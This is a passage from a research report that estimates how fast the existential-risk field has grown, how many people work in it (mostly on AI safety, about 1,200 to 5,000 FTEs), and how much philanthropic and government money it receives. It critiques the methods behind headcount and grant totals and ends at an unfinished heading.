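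People writing about AI may use "existential risk" more loosely than they used to, which would inflate recent totals, but this can't explain most of the growth up to 2023. Jehn and colleagues report that about a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, which would be about 38 of the 150 in 2023. Even if none of those 38 belonged in the count and all 10 documents from 2010 did, growth would still be about 20% a year. AI also comes up in the other clusters, so this isn't a strict lower limit, but the error would have to be very large to account for most of the growth.

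Loose use of the phrase "existential risk" could matter more after 2023, now that it is common in public debate about AI. A paper on chatbots in schools could pass both the keyword search and the test of shared references if it mentioned existential risk in its introduction and cited a well-known book on superintelligence. The AI cluster already includes papers on AI's benefits for data analysis and on its use in government bureaucracies. TERRA's falling share of relevant papers suggests that irrelevant uses of such terms were spreading well before 2017.

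The simplest check would be to count papers that use "global catastrophic risk" separately. Authors rarely use this term loosely, which is why Jehn and colleagues recommend it as the field's main label. If papers with "existential risk" multiplied after 2023 while papers with "global catastrophic risk" did not, looser use of "existential risk" would be a likely reason, though a real shift of interest towards AI could have a similar effect.

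AI may also have inflated totals by helping people write papers. NCSES warns that AI-generated results and paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship, make simple counts harder to interpret. It cites research finding that paper mills' output doubled every 1.5 years. These warnings concern science in general, and it isn't known how far they apply to a small field where such papers might bring less reward.

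Chatbots probably had only a minor effect on the growth rate up to 2023, because capable ones had been widely available for only about a year. If they raised output in 2023 by a fifth, growth since 2010 would have been 21% a year without them instead of 23%. The effect could be much larger in 2024 to 2026. Sound papers written with AI's help still belong in a count of publications, but they could make the count rise quickly even if no more people were working on the subject.

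## How many people work on existential risk?

The number of papers can rise because of a new label, looser language or chatbots, so a count of people is a separate check on the field's growth. Nobody seems to have published one for the whole field. Most attempts cover only AI. The most detailed of these puts the number at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, and a looser estimate from early 2026 is "a few thousand people". Only partial figures exist for pandemics, nuclear war and other risks. Combining all these figures gives a rough estimate of 1,200 to 5,000 FTEs, most of them working on AI, but the upper end depends heavily on guesses.

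### Early counts of AI safety researchers

The AI counts usually separate technical work (the science and engineering of making advanced AI systems safe) from non-technical work such as policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy. Until 2022 most figures were rough impressions. McAleese (2022) collected several in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. A Vox article put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it below 100 in 2021. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2022 that there were about ten groups of about ten researchers each, up from about 30 researchers in 2017. One forum post from the same year gave a figure of 100 to 200, and another gave about 150.

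McAleese then listed organisations and estimated how many researchers each had, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and questions to people who worked there. The total was 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. Of the 277, 80 were independent researchers, students and people on training programmes who belonged to none of the listed organisations. McAleese found them by going through the authors on the AI Alignment Forum.

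McAleese's range for the total is 140 to 761. These are the sums of the lower and upper bounds for every organisation, so the true total would be near 140 only if McAleese's estimates were far too high for almost all of them. If the errors are unrelated, the range is wider than it needs to be. But some errors shift the total in one direction. Missing an organisation can only make the total too low, and a broad definition of safety research raises every organisation's figure.

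In December 2022, the charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. It combined three of its own estimates to get this figure, which became widely used.

| Starting point | Technical: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
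| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which uses the relevant share of academic computer science | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list, with small changes | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

80,000 Hours combined the three estimates with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the cube root. This gives about 312 technical and 107 non-technical workers, or 419 in all, close to the published 400. An ordinary average would have given about 460, because it gives more weight to an unusually high figure, here the 580 that came partly from academic computer science. If the approach behind the 580 was the most realistic of the three, 400 was too low.

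80,000 Hours spent about two days on the estimate and acknowledged its uncertainty. The estimate also isn't independent of McAleese's count, which was one of its three inputs, so the close agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that either is right. The charity also estimated that about 800 people work in supporting roles, but the interval of 2 to 2,357 is too wide to be of much use.

### How McAleese counted in 2025

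McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, repeated the exercise with much longer lists. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, and noted when each one opened or closed. McAleese then estimated each organisation's FTEs after checking its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and added up the estimates to get the totals. Each estimate was "an intuitive guess", according to the post's comments.

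The technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs. Excluding the three that had closed or stopped technical work by 2025 leaves 604 FTEs. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR, which tests what AI models can do, with 31. A few entries have only one person. McAleese gives the non-technical total as 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, although the published table adds up to 489 FTEs at 45. The largest non-technical entries are the European AI Office with 50 and the Centre for the Governance of AI with 40. The rounded totals are 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 combined.

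Readers soon found mistakes. One noticed that Apart Research, which runs short research projects, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the table now lists 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said its entry of 10 was much too low and suggested 18. McAleese's 2022 list had put it at 25. Since estimates for one well-known group ranged from 10 to 25, no single row deserves much confidence. The total is probably more accurate, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel across 70 rows.

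### Why the fitted growth rates are unreliable

McAleese fitted trend lines to the data from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year and non-technical FTEs by about 30%. But McAleese had no record of how many people each organisation employed in earlier years, and so assumed that each had employed its current number of staff since it opened. An organisation that opened in 2015 with one person and hired steadily until it had 10 in 2025 would be counted as having 10 in every one of those years.

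| Assumption | Staff in 2015 | Staff in 2020 | Staff in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff in every year | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| One person at the start, then steady hiring | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 26% |

Under McAleese's assumption, this organisation adds 10 people to the field in 2015 and no one afterwards. The early totals are too high, so the fitted growth rate is too low.

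The effect on the technical list is large because few of its organisations are old. Only three organisations on the list existed in 2010: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. McAleese's method gives them 50 FTEs that year, including 30 at DeepMind, which had only just opened. The table below compares this method with one that assumes each organisation on the same list started with one person and hired steadily. Organisations that closed reach their listed size in the year they closed.

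| Assumption | Technical FTEs in 2010 | In 2015 | In 2025 | Average growth per year, 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff in every year | 50 | 56 | 604 | 18% |
| One person at the start, then steady hiring | 9 | 25 | 604 | 32% |

These averages use only the first and last years, so the upper one differs from McAleese's fitted 21%. A reader who had been around the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were doing such research that year, which fits the lower row much better. McAleese agreed that the figure of about 50 for that year was too high and suggested steady hiring as a more realistic model, though it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

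Staff numbers can also fall. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's statement that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who once focused on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, had left. McAleese's method can't capture such a change because it gives OpenAI 15 technical FTEs in every year from 2016 to 2025. A method that assumed steady hiring would miss it too.

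The 30% annual growth rate for non-technical work also means very little, because it is measured from such a small base in 2010. McAleese found that a straight line fits these data well, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. The 30% must therefore be some kind of average. It appears to be the annual growth needed to go from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 fifteen years later. Those 10 FTEs are all governance staff at DeepMind, the only organisation on the list in 2010, and it is hard to believe that DeepMind had ten people working on governance in the year it opened. Starting from one person instead would give 51% a year.

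### Growth between the 2022 and 2025 counts

Comparing McAleese's two totals avoids this difficulty, because each covers the organisations as they were at the time. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year, and non-technical staff from 100 to 500, or 71% a year. The other available rates are in the table.

| Estimate | Kind of work | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
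| Todd's rough figures, 30 and 100 | Technical | 2017 to 2022 | 27% |
| Curve fitted by McAleese in 2022 | Technical | 2000 to 2022 | 28% |
| Curve fitted by McAleese in 2025 | Technical | 2010 to 2025 | 21% |
| McAleese's rounded totals | Technical | 2022 to 2025 | 26% |
| Line fitted by McAleese in 2025 | Non-technical | 2010 to 2025 | 30% |
| McAleese's rounded totals | Non-technical | 2022 to 2025 | 71% |

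The 2022 curve is higher than the 2025 curve partly because in 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing. This assumption makes the 2022 curve the better guide to long-run growth, even though it is based on a shorter list of organisations.

The two totals aren't directly comparable either. In 2025 McAleese added many organisations that already existed in 2022. Twelve of these, with 123 FTEs between them, are on the non-technical side, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society. Another 21 extra FTEs come from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose count rose from 4 to 25. The figure of 4 followed complaints from readers in 2022 that hardly anyone there worked on AI safety. In 2025 a member of the centre objected that the 25 covered a broad range of work on AI ethics and the humanities, and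 suggested that perhaps a quarter was relevant, which would be about six people.

If those 12 organisations and the Leverhulme Centre had been their present size in 2022, the non-technical total that year would have been about 230 instead of 86, and growth since then would have been about 29% a year. Some of them must have grown, so the true rate is probably above 29%, but it could easily be well below 71%.

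The 2022 and 2025 technical lists differ in ways that partly offset each other. The 2025 list includes nine university groups, with 78 FTEs, that are missing from the 2022 list, although all of them date from 2022 or earlier. It also leaves out, apart from a couple of named individuals, any equivalent of the 80 people outside organisations whom McAleese counted in 2022. Removing those 80 from the 2022 total would raise growth to about 45% a year, and then adding the nine groups at their present size would bring it back to about 30%. A growth rate of 25% to 35% a year seems reasonable for technical work.

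New organisations are the best evidence that the growth is real. About 240 technical and 195 non-technical FTEs are at organisations that opened in 2023 or later, together 40% of the total on the lists. Some of these people will have moved from older groups, but older groups have mostly kept hiring. The AI Security Institute, which did not exist when McAleese made the first count, has 75 FTEs across the two lists.

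### Who the 2025 count leaves out

Several readers thought that 1,100 was too low. A researcher in academic AI safety argued that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many people do such work at institutions that don't use that label. The same reader pointed out that Chinese research groups were missing, including some that do use it. McAleese agreed that the count was a proxy. For example, it would not include an academic who splits their time between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing ways to align them. It might also miss someone who works on AI safety full-time, if neither they nor their department uses the term.

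McAleese's estimates for company teams surprised readers most. McAleese counted 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. One reader asked why the numbers were so small, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese had used the companies' research agendas and publications to try to count only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. McAleese conceded that this could be an underestimate because the companies were growing quickly, and that many other staff might work on safety some of the time. The published non-technical list includes OpenAI and DeepMind but no governance staff at Anthropic.

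One reader observed that McAleese now counted more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2022 count had implied fewer than 50. If each new count adds people who were already working in the field, the latest count is missing people too, and the true number may be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025.

McAleese replied that the list was longer but that the assumption about past staffing had also changed. The changed assumption explains most of the difference. Assuming steady hiring, the 2025 list gives about 34 technical FTEs in 2016, still below 50. The revisions therefore don't show that the present count is far too low. The complaints about companies and universities are better evidence, because they come from people who know of staff the list omits.

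The count of 1,100 also includes some people who don't work on existential risk. Not everyone at a broad policy institute works on extreme risks, as the Leverhulme example shows. The technical list also covers work on jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), robustness and AI security, some of which is ordinary product safety. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and applying that definition strictly would exclude some of the 1,100. The count probably omits more people than it wrongly includes, because it makes no allowance for most academics.

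### Figures for 2026

There seems to be no count for 2026 comparable to McAleese's. If the 1,100 had grown by 25% to 30% in a year, it would have reached about 1,400 by September 2026, but this is a projection and has the same gaps as the original count.

Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". An unsigned online summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figures as about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It lists roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

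McAleese's lists have only 105 people at the first three of these companies, including 25 at OpenAI. Hiring since September 2025 can hardly explain an eightfold difference at OpenAI, so the two counts more likely cover different kinds of work. As Mentat notes, Olson's count doesn't define a safety role, and alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy are different jobs. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's would raise the 2025 total to nearly 1,400 if all 373 people belong in the field, but would hardly change it if most of them handle everyday misuse. This uncertainty is important because these companies may employ a quarter of everyone in the field or less than a tenth.

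80,000 Hours has also raised its estimate well above its old figure of 400. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an article it published in early 2026, says that even 1,100 might be an undercount because that figure covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The article's own estimate is "a few thousand people", but it gives no calculation. The rise from 400 isn't a measure of growth, because the new estimate has a wider scope than the one in 2022. It covers work on the most important risks from AGI, including the use of AI to seize power and the treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own.

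Todd gave a similar answer to a newsletter reader who asked how many people work on each kind of AI risk. Based on knowing the organisations, Todd was fairly confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Todd also wrote that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions), but these had not come out. The two answers come from people with close ties, so they amount to one informed opinion. Tens of thousands is probably too high, but it is much less clear whether the number is nearer 1,500 or 4,000.

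Training fellowships, which typically pair newcomers with experienced researchers, could soon raise the total. They were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice McAleese's total count of FTEs. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Another 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance produce perhaps several hundred graduates a year.

The number of people who complete fellowships is higher than the number who join the field, because some complete more than one and others don't find work in it. MATS, one of the best-known research programmes, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If every fellowship matched that rate, a single year's 2,000 to 2,500 graduates would add 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double the field. But MATS is unusually selective, and short or remote courses probably place a smaller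 share of their graduates. Employers also say they lack senior researchers to supervise juniors, which limits how many they can hire. If a quarter of the graduates found and kept jobs, the field would gain 500 to 625 people, roughly half of the 2025 total.

Fellows also complicate a count while they are training. If the average fellowship lasted three months, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would amount to 500 to 625 FTEs over the year. McAleese lists MATS at 20 FTEs, which probably includes few if any of its trainees. Including all fellows would make the total much higher, even with no additional employees.

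Some of the growth is outside research. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and organisations also employ managers, event organisers and finance staff. Only some of the counts include these people. In 2022 McAleese used "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, while 80,000 Hours put supporting roles in a separate total. Headcount also becomes a worse measure of research capacity as AI systems do more of the research, because a team of ten with many AI agents may do work that once needed a much larger staff.

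### Staff who work on other risks

There are few general existential-risk institutes, but their staff are hard to count. McAleese's 2025 list, which counts only their work on AI, gives three FTEs to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ten to the Future of Life Institute and five to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute. The Cambridge centre must have had more than three staff in the past, since eight of TERRA's most active volunteers in 2018 worked there.

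An institute's web pages can also make its staff seem much larger than it is. A reader who checked the Cambridge centre's list of people working on AI in 2022 found many affiliates, advisers and co-founders but only about three research staff. McAleese then counted three full-time researchers and four affiliates, and lowered the estimate from five to three. At the Leverhulme Centre, McAleese found 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. Counting everyone on these pages as full-time staff would give a figure several times too high.

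No count like McAleese's seems to exist for catastrophic biological risk, nuclear war or food resilience (ways to feed people after a disaster that ruins harvests or stops trade). The obstacles to making one differ in each case.

Work on biological catastrophes is hard to separate from work on ordinary outbreaks, because a good policy for major pandemics is often useful against the very worst ones too. In AI, by contrast, much of what makes today's products safer may do little to prevent human extinction. If a public-health institute has 100 staff, of whom five study engineered pandemics and the other 95 work on disease surveillance and vaccines, it could reasonably be counted as five FTEs or 100. Across the world's health agencies, the difference between those two ways of counting would be far larger than any count of AI researchers.

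Arms-control specialists, diplomats and weapons experts have long worked on the risk of nuclear war, but most would not think of themselves as part of an existential-risk community. Counting the climate scientists who model nuclear winter would require asking each team how much of its time it spends on the subject.

Food resilience should be the easiest of the three to count. Few groups appear to study global food shocks, so compiling a list by McAleese's method might take only days. The compiler would still have to decide whether to include agricultural scientists whose drought-resistant crops would also help after a nuclear war.

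Publications give a rough estimate of how many people work on existential risks other than AI. Jehn and colleagues counted roughly 150 documents for 2023, of which about 112 don't focus on AI. If each took one person a year of full-time work, they represent about 110 FTEs. At three months per document, the figure would be 28 FTEs, and at two years it would be 224. The estimate leaves out everyone who doesn't publish and all research that doesn't use the relevant terms, so 110 is more likely to be too low than too high.

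Another rough guess, from about the time of the 80,000 Hours estimate, is that the effective altruism movement had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future. Subtracting the 400 who worked directly on AI leaves 600 to 1,600. Some of these were surely students, donors or people in supporting roles in AI safety, so fewer people must have been employed to work on other risks. But the guess leaves out scientists and officials with no connection to the movement, who may be the majority of those working on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

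### A range for the whole field

There is no published total, so the best available figure is the estimate below, assembled from these pieces. It covers people whose main job is to study or reduce existential and global catastrophic risks as such. It leaves out people whose work helps only as a side effect, such as most vaccine developers and arms-control diplomats.

| Part of the field | Low (FTEs) | High (FTEs) | Where the figures come from |
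|---|---|---|---|
| AI, technical and non-technical | 1,100 | 4,000 | Low: McAleese's 2025 count. High: one reading of 80,000 Hours' "a few thousand" |
| All other risks, and general research | 100 | 1,000 | Low: 2023 publications, at one person-year each. High: near the middle of the 600 to 1,600 left in effective altruism |
| Total | 1,200 | 5,000 | Sum of the two parts |

The lower AI figure is based on a list of organisations and the upper one on informed opinion, so the range is not a confidence interval. The high figure for other risks is little more than a placeholder, and a proper count of biosecurity staff could show that it is too low. The sources date from about 2022 to early 2026. For AI, 1,500 to 3,000 FTEs seems most likely in late 2026, because the 2025 figure of 1,100 was missing academics and company staff and the field has grown since.

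AI accounts for more than half of the total headcount, even using the low estimate for AI and the high one for everything else. It makes up only about a quarter of the literature, perhaps because AI safety staff publish less in journals or don't use the field's terms. Part of the difference could also come from uneven counting, since people have spent years listing AI safety organisations and nobody has done the same for nuclear war.

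These figures are not enough to calculate a growth rate for the whole field, because there is no earlier total for staff working on risks other than AI. Technical AI safety has probably grown by 25% to 35% a year, somewhat faster than the 23% for the literature. If the number of staff working on other risks had stayed the same since 2022, the whole field would have grown more slowly than its AI part. How much more slowly would depend on whether those staff number 100 or 1,000.

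## How much money is spent on it each year?

Philanthropic funders gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals add up the figures for each funder in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled by Manifund, a charity funding platform. For catastrophic biological risk, Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, reports $65 million for 2025 and more than $150 million for 2026 up to September in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Much of this money was promised for work over several years, and the figures leave out nearly all spending by governments and AI companies. A few donors supply most of the philanthropic money.

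### Three ways to estimate a year's spending

The most common method is to add up grants from funders' public databases. Anyone can check the sum, but a grant's date shows when the funder promised the money, not when the recipient spent it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for the forecasting group Epoch AI over three. Adding up grants by date counts all $138 million in 2026, although the two grants pay for only about $58 million of work a year.

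Funders can promise much more than they have paid out. By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, according to press reports cited by Manifund. It had approved agreements worth over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. An estimate of total grants could reasonably use any of these three figures.

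Some grant recipients also make grants themselves. In 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has made about $9 million of its own grants in 2026. Adding both funders' grants may count some of the same money twice, in different years.

Databases also have gaps. Coefficient Giving's database does not show its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. The public database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants until it closed in August 2026, is missing about 123 of the fund's 823 grants. Totals for past years can also change. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because it re-dated or reclassified some grants.

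A second method is to add up the budgets of the organisations that do the work. This counts a regrant once, provided the list leaves out organisations that only pass money on. Annual accounts also record spending in the year it happened. US charities file theirs with the tax authority, and Manifund uses these filings as one source for Trace, its database of grants. But universities and AI companies don't list safety research separately in their public accounts.

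Fundraising announcements are a poor guide to annual spending. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that the research organisation secured in 2025. McAleese's staff list gives it 15 FTEs, so a one-year budget of $30 million would be $2 million per FTE. Most of the money must therefore be for later years or for growth. One listed supporter is Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy set up with $55 million, so some of the same money may also be counted in both funders' totals.

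The third method multiplies the number of workers by the cost of each. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, applies it to four AI companies. The post multiplies a guess at how many people worked on safety at each company by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover benefits, offices, travel and computing. The doubling is based on two charities' tax returns, which showed total expenses of 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research.

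For the four companies together, this method gives $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It is the only one of the three methods that is much use for estimating company spending, but the estimate is no more reliable than the guesses behind it. It probably misses much of the spending on computing, since a safety team at a large AI company can use far more computing than a charity could afford. Adding a headcount estimate to a grant total also double-counts anyone whose salary comes from a grant.

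### Estimates up to 2024

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017.

Cremer and Kemp's tally of one foundation's grants gives an early indication of spending on existential risk as a whole. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks in general, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to risks from AI. This totals $332 million, or roughly $47 million a year if the giving began in 2015. The yearly amounts surely varied, and the total leaves out other funders.

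According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Open Philanthropy made about $46 million of AI safety grants in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund made $4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor is the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. The overview excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice.

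Estimates of annual spending can depend heavily on how a single gift is counted. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than the combined value of all the AI safety grants that Manifund lists for 2025. The overview's chart leaves this gift out. A reader who made a rival table assumed the institute could sell the coins for $300 million and would spend the proceeds over ten years, which gives $30 million a year. The overview's author put the institute's actual grants for 2024 at about $5 million.

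The two tables in the comments under *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* give different totals for 2024. The reader projected $189 million, including $30 million for AI companies' own safety teams and $20 million for a British government taskforce. The author later calculated $111 million from grant data. That total includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and about $10 million of grants from OpenAI, but excludes the taskforce and the companies' safety teams. Without those two items, the reader's total is $139 million. Most of the remaining difference comes from the Future of Life Institute and from Open Philanthropy, which gave less than the reader had expected.

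Even $111 million now looks too low. That total includes $64 million attributed to Open Philanthropy, but the foundation has since published a figure of $168 million for 2024. It also published a smaller figure for technical AI safety alone in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The table lists these alongside the later figures.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
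|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46M | $157M | – |
| AI safety grants in the public database, as the overview's author classified them | $64M | – | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | Over $1,000M expected |
| The foundation's main AI fund, from its public database | – | $324M | $241M so far |
| That fund plus one for global catastrophic risks in general | – | $409M | $287M so far |

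Fieldbuilding means training programmes, events and similar work to bring people into the field, so differing definitions probably explain much of the gap between $46 million and $168 million. Using the larger figure would raise the 2024 total for all funders from $111 million to about $216 million.

### AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's figures for 2025 total $566 million: $409 million from Coefficient Giving, $60 million from Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors), $35 million from SFF, $30 million from the Swiss charity Macroscopic and about $32 million from four smaller funders. The 2024 total was $111 million, but the fivefold increase overstates the growth in giving, which seems closer to a doubling or slightly more. Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly doubled when defined the same way in both years, and the 2024 table didn't include Longview or Macroscopic.

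The $566 million includes some money that isn't for AI. Coefficient Giving's general fund for catastrophic risks accounts for $85 million, and the total would be $481 million without it. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86% of SFF's $34 million went to AI. The total also omits some funding. It has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, which deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months, and it leaves out $7 million of grants from the Future of Life Institute. Manifund uses its own best guesses for funders that don't publish their grants.

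The $1.85 billion for 2026 is much less secure, because it adds forecasts to partial results.

- Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion is more than half of it. In August alone the foundation committed $352 million. Yet its public database showed only $287 million for the year when Manifund compiled its November figures, so anyone relying on the database would miss most of the money. The CEO's letter had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.
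- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it still hadn't published a list.
- Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down.
- Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit and also covers its other interests, including animal welfare.

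Without the last three, the total would be about $1.3 billion. These forecasts can change a lot in a few months. The mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million for Longview, based on doubling the growth in its reported giving over half a year, and $30 million for SFF. By November, the SFF forecast had risen to $64 million.

Double-counting distorts the total far less than multi-year grants do. BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons (a platform on which several donors pool grants) and the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund redistribute other funders' money. Their expected giving for 2026 is $68 million. Even if other funders had already counted all of it, removing it would lower the total by less than 4%.

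### Biological and nuclear risk

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million in the first nine months of 2026. Its biosecurity team concentrates on worst-case pandemics, so these figures cover a narrower field than public health. SFF gave about $2.4 million to biological risk in 2025, or 7% of its grants that year. Together, the two funders gave roughly $67 million in 2025, which is a minimum for the field because it leaves out other foundations and all government programmes. Adding Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants to Manifund's AI total gives about $630 million for AI and biological risk in 2025.

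The same funders' accounts are not enough to calculate total spending on nuclear risk. SFF gave about $2.4 million in 2025 to all causes other than AI and biology. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* describes a shift towards AI from earlier years, when nuclear war had a larger share. Longview runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund but doesn't publish the amount. Longview directed over $75 million in 2025, and Manifund attributes over $60 million of that to AI safety, leaving roughly $15 million for nuclear weapons and everything else. Together, the two funders probably gave less than $20 million to nuclear risk, and perhaps much less. A full total would also require the accounts of governments and older peace and security foundations.

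### Government institutes and AI companies

Government money could have more than doubled the overview's 2024 total of $111 million. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $127 million at the time) for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. If the taskforce had spent it all in 2024, that year's total would have been about $238 million. Spreading the money over five years would have added about $25 million, for a total of about $137 million.

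Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of what three public bodies cost in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 75 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The overview puts the full annual cost of a worker at $300,000 at Conjecture, a small AI safety company, and up to $600,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. At those rates, the three bodies would cost $40 million to $80 million, including $23 million to $45 million for the AI Security Institute. Civil servants usually earn less than company researchers, but the AI Security Institute also pays for computing.

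| What the 2025 total includes | At $300,000 per worker | At $600,000 per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants only | $570M | $570M |
| Grants and the three public bodies | $610M | $650M |
| The same, plus McAleese's 105 safety staff at three AI companies | $640M | $710M |
| The same, but with Olson's 373 safety staff at four companies | $720M | $870M |

Public bodies therefore add only about 7% to 14% to the grant total. Company spending is harder to estimate, because it is unclear which staff to count and pay has risen sharply. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* mentions safety researchers who could earn millions of dollars a year at large AI companies. If the 105 people in McAleese's count cost $2 million each a year, the total would be $210 million.

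Some government programmes also mix public and private money. The British institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation already in Manifund's total. Counting the whole fund as government spending would count part of it twice. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised to donate computing for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. NVIDIA values the gift at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, and Manifund leaves it out of the total.

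### Does the money fit the number of workers?

Headcount provides a check on the grant totals. McAleese estimated the staff of each organisation on a list and arrived at a total of 1,100 FTEs for 2025. At $300,000 to $600,000 each, they would cost $330 million to $660 million, a range that includes the grant total of $566 million.

That comparison is unfair because grants don't pay for everyone on the list. Without the 135 people at the three public bodies and the 105 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the list has 860 people, who would cost $258 million to $516 million. The grants exceed the lower figure by $308 million and the upper one by $50 million. Many policy and advocacy staff must also cost less than $300,000 each. If all 860 people cost $200,000 each, double a salary of $100,000, the total would be $172 million.

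Workers missing from McAleese's count could explain part of the gap. The count leaves out most academics and probably most trainees, some of whom live on grants. At $450,000 each, $566 million would pay for about 1,260 people, so the count would have to omit about 400 to explain the whole gap. That is possible, though trainees cost much less than $450,000 each. Computing and other non-wage costs could explain more of it. If expenses at most organisations were 3.3 times wages, as at Redwood Research, rather than double, each worker would cost 65% more.

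The timing of grants is probably the main reason. Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in 2025, while the number of technical staff was growing by perhaps 25% to 35% a year. Unless the cost per worker rose sharply, much of the new money must have been for people organisations hadn't yet hired. If a third of the $566 million was for later years, spending in 2025 was about $377 million, well within the range for 860 people. Grant-funded spending on AI safety that year was probably between $300 million and $500 million.

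The mismatch is larger in 2026. At $300,000 to $600,000 per worker, $1.85 billion would pay for 3,100 to 6,200 people for a year, but the whole AI safety workforce, including company and government staff, was probably 1,500 to 3,000. Organisations can't have hired fast enough to spend it all within the year, so the figure is better read as money becoming available to the field than as spending in 2026.

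### How many people decide on the grants?

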